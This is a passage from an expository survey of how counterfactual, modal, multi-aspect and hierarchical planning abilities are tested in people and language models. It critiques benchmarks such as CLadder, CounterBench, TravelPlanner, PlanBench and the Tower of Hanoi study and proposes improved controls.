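Y is its growth in centimetres, X is the number of doses of fertiliser, and U is the effect of everything else, such as soil and light. One plant received a single dose and grew 5 centimetres. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, set out the three steps for working out what would have happened otherwise:

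1. Abduction: infer the hidden factors from what happened. Since 5 = 2 × 1 + U, U is 3.
2. Intervention: change the fact in question and keep the hidden factors. X becomes 0 and U stays at 3.
3. Prediction: calculate the result. Y = 2 × 0 + 3 = 3.

Without fertiliser, this plant would have grown 3 centimetres. Predicting how a new plant will grow is a different problem, because there are no observations yet from which to infer its U. Suppose U averages 2 across all plants but 4 among plants that are already thriving, and gardeners tend to withhold fertiliser from the thriving ones.

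| Question | Value of U | Growth without fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| How much did the unfertilised plants grow? (association) | 4 on average | 4 cm |
| How much will a new plant grow if we give it none? (intervention) | 2 on average | 2 cm |
| How much would this plant have grown without its dose? (counterfactual) | 3, inferred | 3 cm |

The answer also depends on the equation, as *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) points out in a similar example about income. If fertiliser doubled a plant's growth instead of adding 2 centimetres, this plant would have grown 2.5 centimetres without it.

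Experiments can't always show which equation is right. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs mechanisms that give the same results in every experiment but different counterfactual answers. Its simplest example can be adapted to medicine. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. Comparing recovery rates with and without the drug can't distinguish these two possibilities. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

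*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves more generally that even perfect knowledge of what every intervention does can leave an error in estimates for an individual. A system therefore can't master counterfactuals through better prediction alone, and also needs evidence or assumptions about the mechanism. A good test should include some questions where the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

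### Mistakes, blame and preparation

To learn from a mistake, an agent has to work out what would have prevented it. If a robot drops a cup, comparing that attempt with others in which it gripped harder may mislead it, because the other cups may have been lighter or drier. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to ask what a different decision would have changed in the same episode, where the circumstances stay fixed and any difference in the result is due to the decision. *WhatIf* (2026) applies this idea to robot arms by judging each alternative action under the mass, friction and disturbances inferred from the actual attempt. Counterfactuals are most useful when mistakes are rare or serious, since an agent that can repeat a task thousands of times may do well enough by comparing averages.

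Whether people benefit from counterfactual thoughts depends on how they use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactuals describes experiments by the psychologist Ruth Byrne in which people who used these thoughts to make plans did better in similar situations later, while people who dwelt on how things could have been worse did not improve.

Blame depends on counterfactuals too. If Suzy throws a rock at a window while Billy ties his shoes, we blame Suzy for the broken window because it wouldn't have broken without her throw, but would have broken even if Billy hadn't tied his shoes. Lewis proposed that causation is this kind of dependence, but the simple version fails when there is a backup. If Billy had been about to throw his own rock, the window would have broken even without Suzy's throw, but her rock would still be the one that broke it. An agent that assigns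 blame therefore has to consider how the damage happened as well as whether it would have happened anyway.

Preparing for several outcomes requires modal reasoning. A walker who packs both a raincoat and sun cream treats rain and sunshine as possible, without having decided which will happen.

### The forked tube

In 2016 the psychologists Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf reported a way to test modal reasoning without words. An experimenter drops an item into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and it may come out of either exit at the bottom. To be sure of catching it, a participant must cover both. Most four-year-olds did so on their first attempt. Two-year-olds usually covered only one exit, as did the chimpanzees and orangutans in the study.

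Brian Leahy and Susan Carey argued in 2020 that the younger children imagine one path for the item and treat it as what will happen rather than as one possibility, so they see no reason to cover the other exit. Leahy and Carey found support in a task with three cups. One sticker is in cup A, and another is in either B or C. A child who guesses that the second sticker is in B, and then forgets that this was a guess, has no reason to prefer A to B. Consistent with this, young children choose A not much more than half the time.

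Young children may fail the tube task for other reasons, such as trouble using both hands at once. A control with two tubes and two items would require the same movements but no reasoning about alternatives. The apes' failure may also be specific to the task. In 2023 Jan Engelmann and colleagues reported that chimpanzees protected two pieces of food from a human competitor more often when either piece could be the target than when they knew which one was the target.

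The forked tube test would suit a robot or an agent in a simulated world, with some changes. An agent that always covers everything would pass without considering possibilities, so the tester should deduct points for each cover and include a tube that leads to only one exit. If a catch earns 10 points and each cover loses 2, covering both exits of the fork earns 6 points, while covering one earns 3 on average. With the single-exit tube, covering only that exit earns 8 points, and also covering a place where the item can't come out lowers the score to 6. To score well with both tubes, an agent must distinguish the exits the item might come out of from places where it can't.

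### CLadder and its shortcuts

For language models, the best-known test of causal reasoning is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It generates yes-or-no questions from formal causal models and covers all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes what causes what, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether a treatment would make recovery more likely. Early models scored only slightly better than chance. Clarke, Karn and colleagues generated 9,866 new questions for *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly, and GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, answered 94.7% correctly.

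The questions were new, but the generator produced patterns that a model can learn. In many questions about treatments, the first two probabilities reveal the answer without the causal description. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question and which number was larger. It scored 87%. When they then removed the background and the causal description from the questions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Even when they removed numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

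Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies on the internet. This explanation is convincing for many of the questions, but less so for counterfactuals. On the questions about what would have happened in a system with no randomness, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. The surface features the random forest used therefore can't explain GPT-5.5's success, although GPT-5.5 may have learned subtler patterns.

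The same models do badly on the 1,200 questions in *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which describe chains of causes with made-up names. A typical question states that one event causes a second, which causes a third and so on, and asks whether the last event would occur without the first. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even with reasoning, while the random forest they had trained on CLadder scored 79.1%.

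GPT-5.5 may have misunderstood the questions rather than failed to follow a chain of causes. The questions make sense only if each event has no other causes, and a model that doesn't assume this will disagree with the answer key. For example, if rain causes wet streets, the streets may still be wet without rain because someone washed them. A tester could check for this misunderstanding by stating that no other causes exist. Several older models gave the same answer to almost every question, which guarantees a score of 50%. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 52.8% to 75.8% by prompting it to lay out the causal structure first.

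### Hidden factors

Vashishtha and colleagues raise the more basic objection that tests like CounterBench leave out abduction. If a question gives all the relevant facts, a model can change one of them and calculate the result without inferring anything from what happened. The researchers therefore built their own test from short computer programs with a hidden number.

In one program, the hidden number r is between 2 and 8. If the input x is 15 or less, the program returns r − x. If x is larger, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. The system being tested is told that a run with x = 10 returned −4, and is asked what the result would have been with x = 20. The first run shows that r was 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. The control condition asks the same question but reveals r, which removes only the need for abduction (inferring r from the first result).

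OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, both from 2025, were 25% to 40% less accurate when the number was hidden. The models could therefore run the programs but had trouble reasoning back from the result to the number. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions, since many had several valid answers and the strictest scoring required all of them. o4-mini met that standard on 76.2% of short programs with one hidden number and on 42.3% of programs with three.

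Vashishtha and colleagues also examined how the models reasoned, and counted trying every possible value of the hidden number as a failure. The method is inefficient, but a model that tries all seven values of r and keeps those that fit has done the abduction correctly. The method becomes unreliable only when there are too many values to try.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.9% to 67.8% on programs like those it had practised on. The model also improved on word problems it had not practised, but scored only 8.1% on programs with an unfamiliar kind of loop.

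The design also works in everyday language, where it can test whether a model notices missing information. Suppose a caterer charges $20 a tray plus an unstated fee, and the bill for five trays is $130. The model is asked what eight trays would have cost. The fee came to $30, so the answer is $190 if the fee was fixed and $208 if it was $6 a tray. A model should give one figure when the question specifies the kind of fee, and both when it doesn't.

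*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on 220 much broader questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100. For half of the score, the grader, GPT-5.4, identifies the causal steps in an answer and checks whether each is clearly stated, but not whether it is true. The other half depends on how well the answer covers a list of expected points. The score is therefore not the share of questions the model got right, and a brief, sensible answer could score badly. Still, broad questions can reveal when a model drops the premise halfway through an answer and goes back to describing a world with smartphones, a fault that short puzzles rarely expose.

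### Changed rules

Researchers also use "counterfactual" for tasks with changed rules, such as the letter-string puzzles with altered alphabets. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add in base 9, where each column is worth nine times the one to its right. 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10. In base 9, 5 + 6 makes eleven, which is one nine and two units, so we write 2 and carry 1, and the answer is 82. GPT-4 was much less accurate in base 9 than in base 10.

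These arithmetic tasks give the solver no past event to explain, so they don't require abduction, which here means inferring hidden factors from what happened. A calculator that works in any base would get a perfect score, even though it couldn't work out what would have happened to a single plant under different conditions. A low score is evidence that a model's arithmetic generalises poorly, but it should not count as a failure of counterfactual reasoning in Pearl's sense.

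### "Might", "must" and "probably"

Tests of modal reasoning often use inferences that are valid in plain logic but fail when someone adds a modal word. One of the simplest combines two statements into one:

| First statement | Second statement | Conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is at the party | Ben is at the party | Both are there | Yes |
| Ann must be there | Ben must be there | Both must be there | Yes |
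| Ann is probably there | Ben is probably there | Both are probably there | No |
| Ann might be there | Ben might be there | They might both be there | No |

If Ann and Ben each have a 60% chance of going to the party and decide independently, the chance that both go is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The inference from "Ann might go" and "Ben might go" to "both might go" fails if one of them has to stay at home with the baby, because Ann goes in one relevant possible world and Ben goes in another, but there is none in which both go.

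*Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang, 2024) tested 29 models on patterns like these, using both ordinary sentences and nonsense words. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model correctly judged 89.5% of the inferences that logicians agree about. Almost all the models accepted the faulty inference with "might".

Some models also contradicted themselves. Suppose nobody knows where Fido the dog is, but either he is inside or he must be in the garden. It is not the case that he must be in the garden, since he might be inside. It doesn't follow that he is inside, but many models concluded that he is. They rejected the same conclusion when the second statement was "he might not be in the garden", which they agreed means the same thing. Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models were overgeneralising from the valid argument without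 "must", in which Fido is inside or in the garden, he is not in the garden, and so he is inside. The models were judged against expert opinion, not the scores of a sample of people. Many people would probably make some of these errors too, since most get the Linda the bank teller problem wrong.

Models have made similar mistakes about obligations. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rule that anyone who wants to drive must have a licence. It would be a mistake to infer that someone who doesn't want to drive need not have a licence, because another rule, such as an employer's, might require one.

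A later, larger test seems to show little improvement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 questions about "probably", "might" and "must". It scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where the right answer was yes and one on questions where it was no, so a model that always said yes would score zero. Only nine models beat the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Google's Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 57.0%.

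These figures understate what the models can do. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and some of the answers they marked as wrong are defensible. In one version, they state that Ann and Ben will each probably be at the party, then ask whether it is false that both will probably be there. They count "yes" as correct, but the statements show only that the conclusion doesn't follow, not that it is false, since Ann and Ben may always go to parties together. Another version begins "Does it not follow that", which many English speakers would hear as an invitation to agree.

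Gemma's results fit this explanation. Its accuracy rounded to 100% when it was asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, a wording that avoids both problems. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% on the same wording, so not every model's errors came from the answer key. A clearer test would offer three answers: the conclusion follows from the statements, the statements rule it out, or they leave it open.

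## Multi-aspect reasoning

Multi-aspect reasoning means reaching an answer by taking several different considerations or descriptions of one situation into account together. A doctor choosing a painkiller does this by considering the patient's age, kidneys and other medicines together, when a dose that suits the first two would be unsafe with another medicine the patient takes. The term isn't established, and no field of research goes by that name.

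Researchers have studied three abilities that "multi-aspect reasoning" could cover: relating several variables at once, switching between different descriptions of the same thing, and weighing competing criteria or points of view. All three differ from reasoning in many successive steps. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) gives the example of counting peas in a box, which takes many steps, though each one demands little.

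### How many variables people can relate

Halford and colleagues define a task's relational complexity as the number of interacting variables that a person must consider together in its hardest step when using the least demanding method available. Their example is choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, the two variables are money and the restaurant. The importance of the occasion adds a third, and may affect the choice more for someone with plenty of money. Hunger adds a fourth if it makes people who aren't really poor spend more freely.

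A short task can still have high relational complexity. Suppose that five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. What day is tomorrow? The answer is Wednesday, but it is hard to work out any part of the puzzle before seeing how the parts fit together.

People often work around the limit by dealing with parts of a problem in turn or by merging several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which relates distance and time but becomes a single number on a dial. The drawback is that the dial alone doesn't show how the speed would change if the same journey took longer.

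Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, made these shortcuts difficult by using statistical interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the others. They had 30 academics complete sentences describing bar graphs of made-up variables, with two to five interacting factors per problem. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three factors and four, and with five factors the academics did no better than chance. According to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the experiment, their confidence fell too. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one comment about the four-factor problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back."

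The often-quoted limit of four variables depends on what is counted as a variable. The 2005 experiment counted only the factors, but the earlier restaurant example also counts the outcome, which would give a four-factor problem five variables.

Each extra yes-or-no factor also doubles the number of bars in a graph, so people might fail simply because there is more to read. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) controlled for this with graphs about cakes, comparing one four-factor problem with a pair of three-factor problems that had about as many words and bars in total. Of 86 students, 63 got both paired three-factor items right, and 50 got both four-factor items right. The extra factor made the problems harder even at about the same length, though most students could still solve them after practice with feedback. Du and Sun did not test five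 factors.

*What Makes Mental Modeling Difficult?* reports an experiment in which participants drew conclusions from two or three statements comparing people on one or two qualities, such as how organised and how helpful they were. Adding a statement or a quality lowered accuracy, and adding both lowered it by more than their separate effects would predict.

### A test of fixed length

A test of multi-aspect reasoning needs factors that interact. In this invented example, the numbers are kilograms of tomatoes from two gardens:

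| Extra water | Fertiliser | Garden A | Garden B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | No | 14 | 14 |
| No | Yes | 13 | 13 |
| Yes | Yes | 17 | 9 |

In garden A the effects simply add. Water is worth 4 kilograms and fertiliser 3, so a gardener can consider them one at a time. In garden B, water adds 4 kilograms without fertiliser and takes away 4 with it, so nobody can say whether to water without knowing about the fertiliser. The size of the interaction is:

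interaction = effect of water with fertiliser − effect of water without fertiliser

This is (17 − 13) − (14 − 10) = 0 in garden A and (9 − 13) − (14 − 10) = −8 in garden B.

Calculating an interaction between two factors takes four yields and three subtractions. Three factors require eight yields and seven subtractions, and four factors require 16 yields and 15 subtractions. To keep the length and the number of steps the same, the tester can combine smaller problems and add a few plain subtractions:

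| Interacting factors | Problems per item | Yields shown | Subtractions in the problems | Plain subtractions added | Total subtractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The tester pads the wording to equal length and counts an item as correct only if every answer in it is right. A system that makes a random slip in 1% of subtractions will get about 86% of the items right at every level, since each item has 15 subtractions and 0.99^15 ≈ 0.86. If the score falls as the number of interacting factors rises, random slips can't explain it.

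As a control, the tester can list the 15 subtractions in order. This keeps the arithmetic but removes the need to work out how the factors relate. The tester should also give the items with and without written working. A system that succeeds only with written working has split the problem into parts, as people try to do, and still has the capacity.

### Descriptions, criteria and viewpoints

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued in *The Emotion Machine* (2006) that people are resourceful because they have several ways of describing the same thing and can switch when one doesn't help. If Charles gives Joan a book, for example, an object has moved, its ownership may have changed, and Charles may have done Joan a favour. A person needs the first description to find the book and the last to decide whether Joan should thank Charles.

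A classic puzzle shows how much it can help to switch to a different description of a problem. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. Trying arrangements could take a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. This puzzle is too famous for testing language models, but a tester could invent others that are hard in the description given and easy in another. If a model fails, then succeeds after a hint such as to consider the colours, it could use the better description but did not find it on its own.

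Weighing criteria is easiest when each one can have its own score, as when someone choosing a flat adds up weighted ratings for price, size and location. Decision theorists have shown that such a sum works only if preferences about some criteria don't depend on the others. A diner who wants white wine with fish and red with beef breaks this condition, because no fixed scores for the two wines can put white ahead in one case and red in the other. A test in which the scores simply add may therefore measure arithmetic and little else. (Ignoring some criteria on purpose can also be sensible, as with take-the-best.)

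Psychologists such as Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock developed a measure called integrative complexity, which scores how a piece of writing handles different points of view. Trained readers give the text a score from 1 to 7. A text that admits only one view scores 1, one that recognises several views without relating them scores 3, and one that explains how they bear on each other scores 5 or more. The score describes the structure of an argument, not whether its conclusion is right. It is also a poor test for language models, because they can easily learn the phrases of a balanced essay. A better test is to change one consideration and check whether the conclusion changes when it should. For example, if a model discusses a child's journey to school but recommends the same school however long the journey is, the journey did not affect its recommendation.

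### Plans with many constraints

Researchers often test AI systems on tasks whose answers must meet many conditions, called constraints. Travel planning is a popular choice because the dates, opening hours, routes and budget must all be compatible.

The best-known early test is TravelPlanner, from 2024. It reports both the share of individual constraints that a system meets and the share of plans that meet all of them (*Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, 2025). The original GPT-4-Turbo agent produced a fully correct plan on only 0.6% of tasks. By December 2025, *TriFlow* (2025) reported 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its harness collects information, drafts a plan, and then checks and repairs it up to eight times. Much of the original failure therefore came from how people used the models, and TravelPlanner is now too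 easy to provide much information about the best systems.

Its successors are harder. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to plan a trip minute by minute, and GPT-5.2 got the whole plan right on 35.0% of the travel tasks. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 533 solvable trips. GPT-5.6, which newer models have since overtaken, scored highest at 46.2%, and the median model scored 6.6%.

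### What a low joint score means

These low scores don't necessarily show that a model can't consider several things together. Suppose a plan has eight constraints, and a model meets each one 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of meeting all eight is:

0.95 × 0.95 × ... (eight times) = 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

If a model satisfies each of eight constraints in 95% of its plans, and the failures are independent, about a third of the plans will break at least one constraint, even if the model has no trouble combining them. The share of plans that satisfy all eight also depends on how much the failures overlap. It could be as low as 60% if no plan had more than one failure, or as high as 95% if all eight constraints always failed together.

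DeepPlanning shows how much this matters. It divides common sense into eight areas, such as opening hours and costs, and separately checks whether the plan meets all the traveller's personal requests. The table uses scores from the leaderboard of Qwen (2026), the Alibaba team behind the test. The last column gives the highest joint score that those separate scores would allow if failures were independent and all trips were equally hard.

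| Model | Common-sense areas passed | All personal requests met | Whole plan right | Highest if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 24% |

Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on both separate measures but got far more plans completely right, because its failures were concentrated in fewer plans. Zhang and colleagues interpret the gap between separate and joint scores as evidence that models struggle to combine correct actions into a coherent plan. GPT-5.2's results don't require that explanation, since its joint score is slightly higher than it would be if the failures were independent. The joint score still matters to someone who wants a usable itinerary.

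A single weak area can also lower the joint score. In TREK, GPT-5.6 met every other requirement on at least 86.7% of the tasks where it applied, but satisfied travellers' unstated needs on only 46.3%. If a traveller mentions having children, for example, the agent has to infer which facilities the family needs. For each kind of service in each city, it must book something that has a facility from a fixed list, and one unsuitable booking fails the whole requirement. Qi and colleagues call these needs the universal bottleneck. But guessing what is on the scoring list is partly an auxiliary demand, so a useful control would be to give the model the list.

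The same arithmetic applies to some tests of relational complexity. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on problems from algebra, biology and chemistry. In one biology task, the models had to name every species in which the same genetic pattern had evolved independently, and an answer counted only if the whole set was right. Average accuracy fell from 35% with four such species to 1% with 25. If errors were independent, a model with a 77% chance of getting each species right would get all four right 35% of the time and all 25 right about 0.1% of the time. The observed fall is no steeper than that.

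The algebra results are better evidence of a limit, because each question has one correct answer, chosen from eight. The models were at least about 91% accurate when a missing number depended on only one or two others, even in 30-by-30 grids. In another task, the last number in each row was the result of adding some of the other columns and subtracting the rest. On a nine-by-nine grid, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing, scoring 21% when guessing would average 12.5%. The other eight columns allow 256 combinations of plus and minus, and a solver can't check one column's sign without the others. On the algebra tasks tested with different token limits, allowing up to 16,384 tokens tended to raise accuracy by only 2 or 3 percentage points. A short computer program could try all 256 combinations, so this weakness may matter little for a model that can run code.

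Constraints can also be hard to meet together because they affect one another. *WorldTravel* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls such constraints tightly coupled. Booking a museum for 10:30, for example, delays lunch and leaves less time for an afternoon tour. GPT-5.2 produced a workable schedule on 32.7% of the 150 tasks when given the information as text, while five people with graduate-level education managed 77.9% on a sample of 30. Across ten models, the average fell from 36.3% with six or seven constraints to 3.4% with ten or eleven. If each constraint had the same independent chance of success, the average would have fallen only to about 19%, so the number of constraints doesn't explain the whole drop.

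Coupling is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is mixed. Of five models tested on the 30 most tightly coupled tasks, three did better than on the full set and two did worse. GPT-5.2 scored 36.7% on these tasks and got the same score when given all the times and durations, so finding that information was not its main problem.

A control could separate the effect of coupling from the effect of the number of constraints. The tester would keep the trip and its constraints the same, but let the museum admit visitors at any of twelve times instead of two. A large improvement in the score would show that the model can handle the constraints when it has more options, but has trouble when one choice restricts the next. If the score hardly changed, the problem would more likely be errors on individual constraints, which a checking step like TriFlow's might repair.

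## Hierarchical planning

Planning means choosing actions by their expected results, so acting out of habit doesn't count, even when the habit is useful. For example, a host whose friends are coming to dinner at seven might plan to put a lasagne in the oven at six because it takes an hour. Hierarchical planning means making these choices at several levels of detail, usually with the broad decisions first. The host might decide to shop, make a lasagne, bake a cake and lay the table before thinking about which bag to take to the shop.

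Hierarchical planning lets a planner put off details until it has enough information to settle them. At noon, someone planning a dinner party can't tell which checkout will have the shortest queue when they shop later, and the rest of the plan doesn't depend on it. A long plan isn't necessarily hierarchical, because a list of 200 moves may contain no broader steps. An outline is also weak evidence of hierarchical planning, because a system can write headings and then ignore them.

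### Task networks and options

A hierarchical task network describes a job in a way that lets a program break it into smaller ones. For the dinner, the program would work like this:

1. It starts with a single task, "serve dinner".
2. It looks for a method, which is a rule for splitting a task into smaller tasks. One method for "serve dinner" lists shopping, lasagne, cake and table, and requires the shopping to come before the cooking.
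3. It splits each of those tasks in the same way. "Get to the shop" might have two methods, walking and driving, and driving applies only if the host has a car.
4. It stops when every remaining task is an action the host can simply carry out, such as picking up a bag. If no method fits a task, the program goes back and tries a different method higher up.

People usually write the methods, which contain much of the program's knowledge. If no method includes ordering takeaway food, the program will never order any, even when the oven is broken. Hierarchy also doesn't make every planning problem manageable. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that no program can determine, for every possible task network, whether a plan exists.

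Reinforcement learning has its own version of a coarse step. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced it in 1999 and called it an option. An option has three parts:

| Part | Simmering the lasagne sauce |
|---|---|
| Start condition | The sauce is in a pan on a lit ring |
| Policy (what to do in each situation) | Stir every minute, and lower the heat if the sauce spits |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the sauce is thick or begins to burn |

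The higher level treats the whole option as one action. Leaving out the usual adjustment for delay, its value is:

value of an option = expected reward while it runs + expected value of the situation when it stops

Suppose a home-made sauce is worth 10 points, a sauce from a jar is worth 7, and each minute at the stove subtracts 0.1. Simmering a home-made sauce for 20 minutes is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and heating the jar for two minutes is worth 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, so the host should simmer. If one home-made sauce in four burns and is worth nothing, simmering is worth only 7.5 − 2 = 5.5, and the jar is better. The host can make this choice without planning the individual steps, such as when to stir.

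A task network produces steps in advance, while an option chooses actions in response to the current situation. Both need useful parts, which people can write by hand. A system such as Soar can also turn solved subgoals into stored rules. Finding good subgoals in an unfamiliar task is harder, and a test that supplies them doesn't measure that ability.

### What subgoals save

Suppose a host is planning a dinner that takes 12 steps, with three choices at each. If the host plans it as one long sequence, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences to search. If the dinner splits into four independent parts of three steps each, the host can search each part separately. Each part has 3³ = 27 possible sequences, for a total of 4 × 27 = 108.

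Choosing the parts takes some effort too. With three candidates for each of the four parts, such as lasagne, curry or stew for the main dish, there are 3⁴ = 81 coarse plans to compare. If the first coarse plan chosen works, the total rises to 189, still about 2,800 times fewer than 531,441.

Parts are independent if the way the host does one makes no difference to the others. A single oven breaks this condition when the lasagne needs 200°C and the cake needs 170°C. The best plan for each dish may have it in the oven at six, and the host can't follow both. To be sure of finding the best combination, the host has to search the two parts together as one six-step sequence:

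| Parts that interfere | Calculation | End points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 3³ | 108 |
| Lasagne and cake | 3⁶ + 2 × 3³ | 783 |
| Lasagne, cake and shopping | 3⁹ + 3³ | 19,710 |
| All four | 3¹² | 531,441 |

It takes less computation to plan the parts separately and then revise only those that clash. Here the host can resolve the clash by baking the cake first. The result may not be the best plan, since separate plans for the lasagne and the cake could each include a trip to the shop.

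Sometimes no order works if the planner finishes one subgoal before starting the next. A well-known example is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C is on top of block A, and block B is beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that begins with A on B moves C to the table and A onto B, but then has to take A off again to lift B. A planner that begins with B on C leaves A underneath both blocks. The solution is to start on the first subgoal by moving C to the table, complete the second by moving B onto C, and then return to the first by moving A onto B.

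Even so, treating subgoals as independent can be a good way to estimate difficulty. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested an old formula that adds up the steps needed for each subgoal and assumes that no action undoes anything. On three sets of puzzles, its ranking of the problems had an average correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest solution. All the puzzles could be solved in 12 steps or fewer, so this may not hold for longer plans, where there are more chances for work on one subgoal to undo another.

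### PlanBench and its successors

Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues built PlanBench, the best-known test of planning in language models, which also uses blocks. A model reads the starting position, the permitted moves and the goal, then writes a plan, which a program checks. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, much as the letter-string puzzles scramble the alphabet. Early models solved some of the ordinary problems but almost none of the disguised ones.

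Debnath and colleagues repeated this comparison on 40 block problems with Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024. It solved 67.5% with the original names and 40.0% when every name was meaningless. It always attempted a plan, but it broke the rules or the required format more often with the meaningless names. Changing the names removes familiar meanings, but it also makes the model keep track of which nonsense word does what. The drop therefore shows that the model depended on the vocabulary, but not that it couldn't plan.

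PlanBench's block problems are small by current standards, with at most five blocks and shortest solutions of up to 16 moves. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 newly generated problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks. The table compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won part of an international competition in 2023.

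| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced with newer models, solved more problems than the conventional program and nearly as many when the names were changed. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the new names, so similar puzzles in its training data may have helped. But changing the names lowered its score by seven problems on those four kinds and also by seven on the four it never recognised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

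The conventional planners still have advantages. They typically need seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics processors. Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, compared with Gemini's 16. The test accepted any valid plan, however long, but conventional planners remain well ahead at finding the shortest one.

Gemini's approach to the block problems is some evidence of planning in levels. It often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This coarse plan avoids the clash in Sussman's puzzle because nothing is in the way when the building starts. The strategy is well known, and the model could have learned it from text, so the result shows that the model can fill in a familiar coarse plan, which is easier than devising a new one.

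### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, on four puzzles that could be made larger. The direct models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and cannot put a larger disk on a smaller one. It suits hierarchical planning unusually well because the task divides into smaller versions of itself. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the nine on top of it. Moving the nine disks can be divided in the same way. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which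 is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test caused some of the failures. Listing every move for the larger stacks took more text than the models could produce. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were unsolvable because the boat was too small for the number of passengers, yet the scoring counted them as failures. When asked instead to write a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens.

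The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable is decisive for those puzzles. Output limits explain less, because the Apple researchers also found that models began to reason less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, even though they had room to continue. Small slips could explain part of the collapse, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without an error. The program is weak evidence that models can plan, because it is a standard textbook exercise that a model may have remembered.

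The reply also points out that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily hard to plan. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while a much shorter block puzzle may offer many plausible moves at every step. Later results have weakened the claim of a general collapse on long plans. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a puzzle about lifts.

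### Work that takes people hours or days

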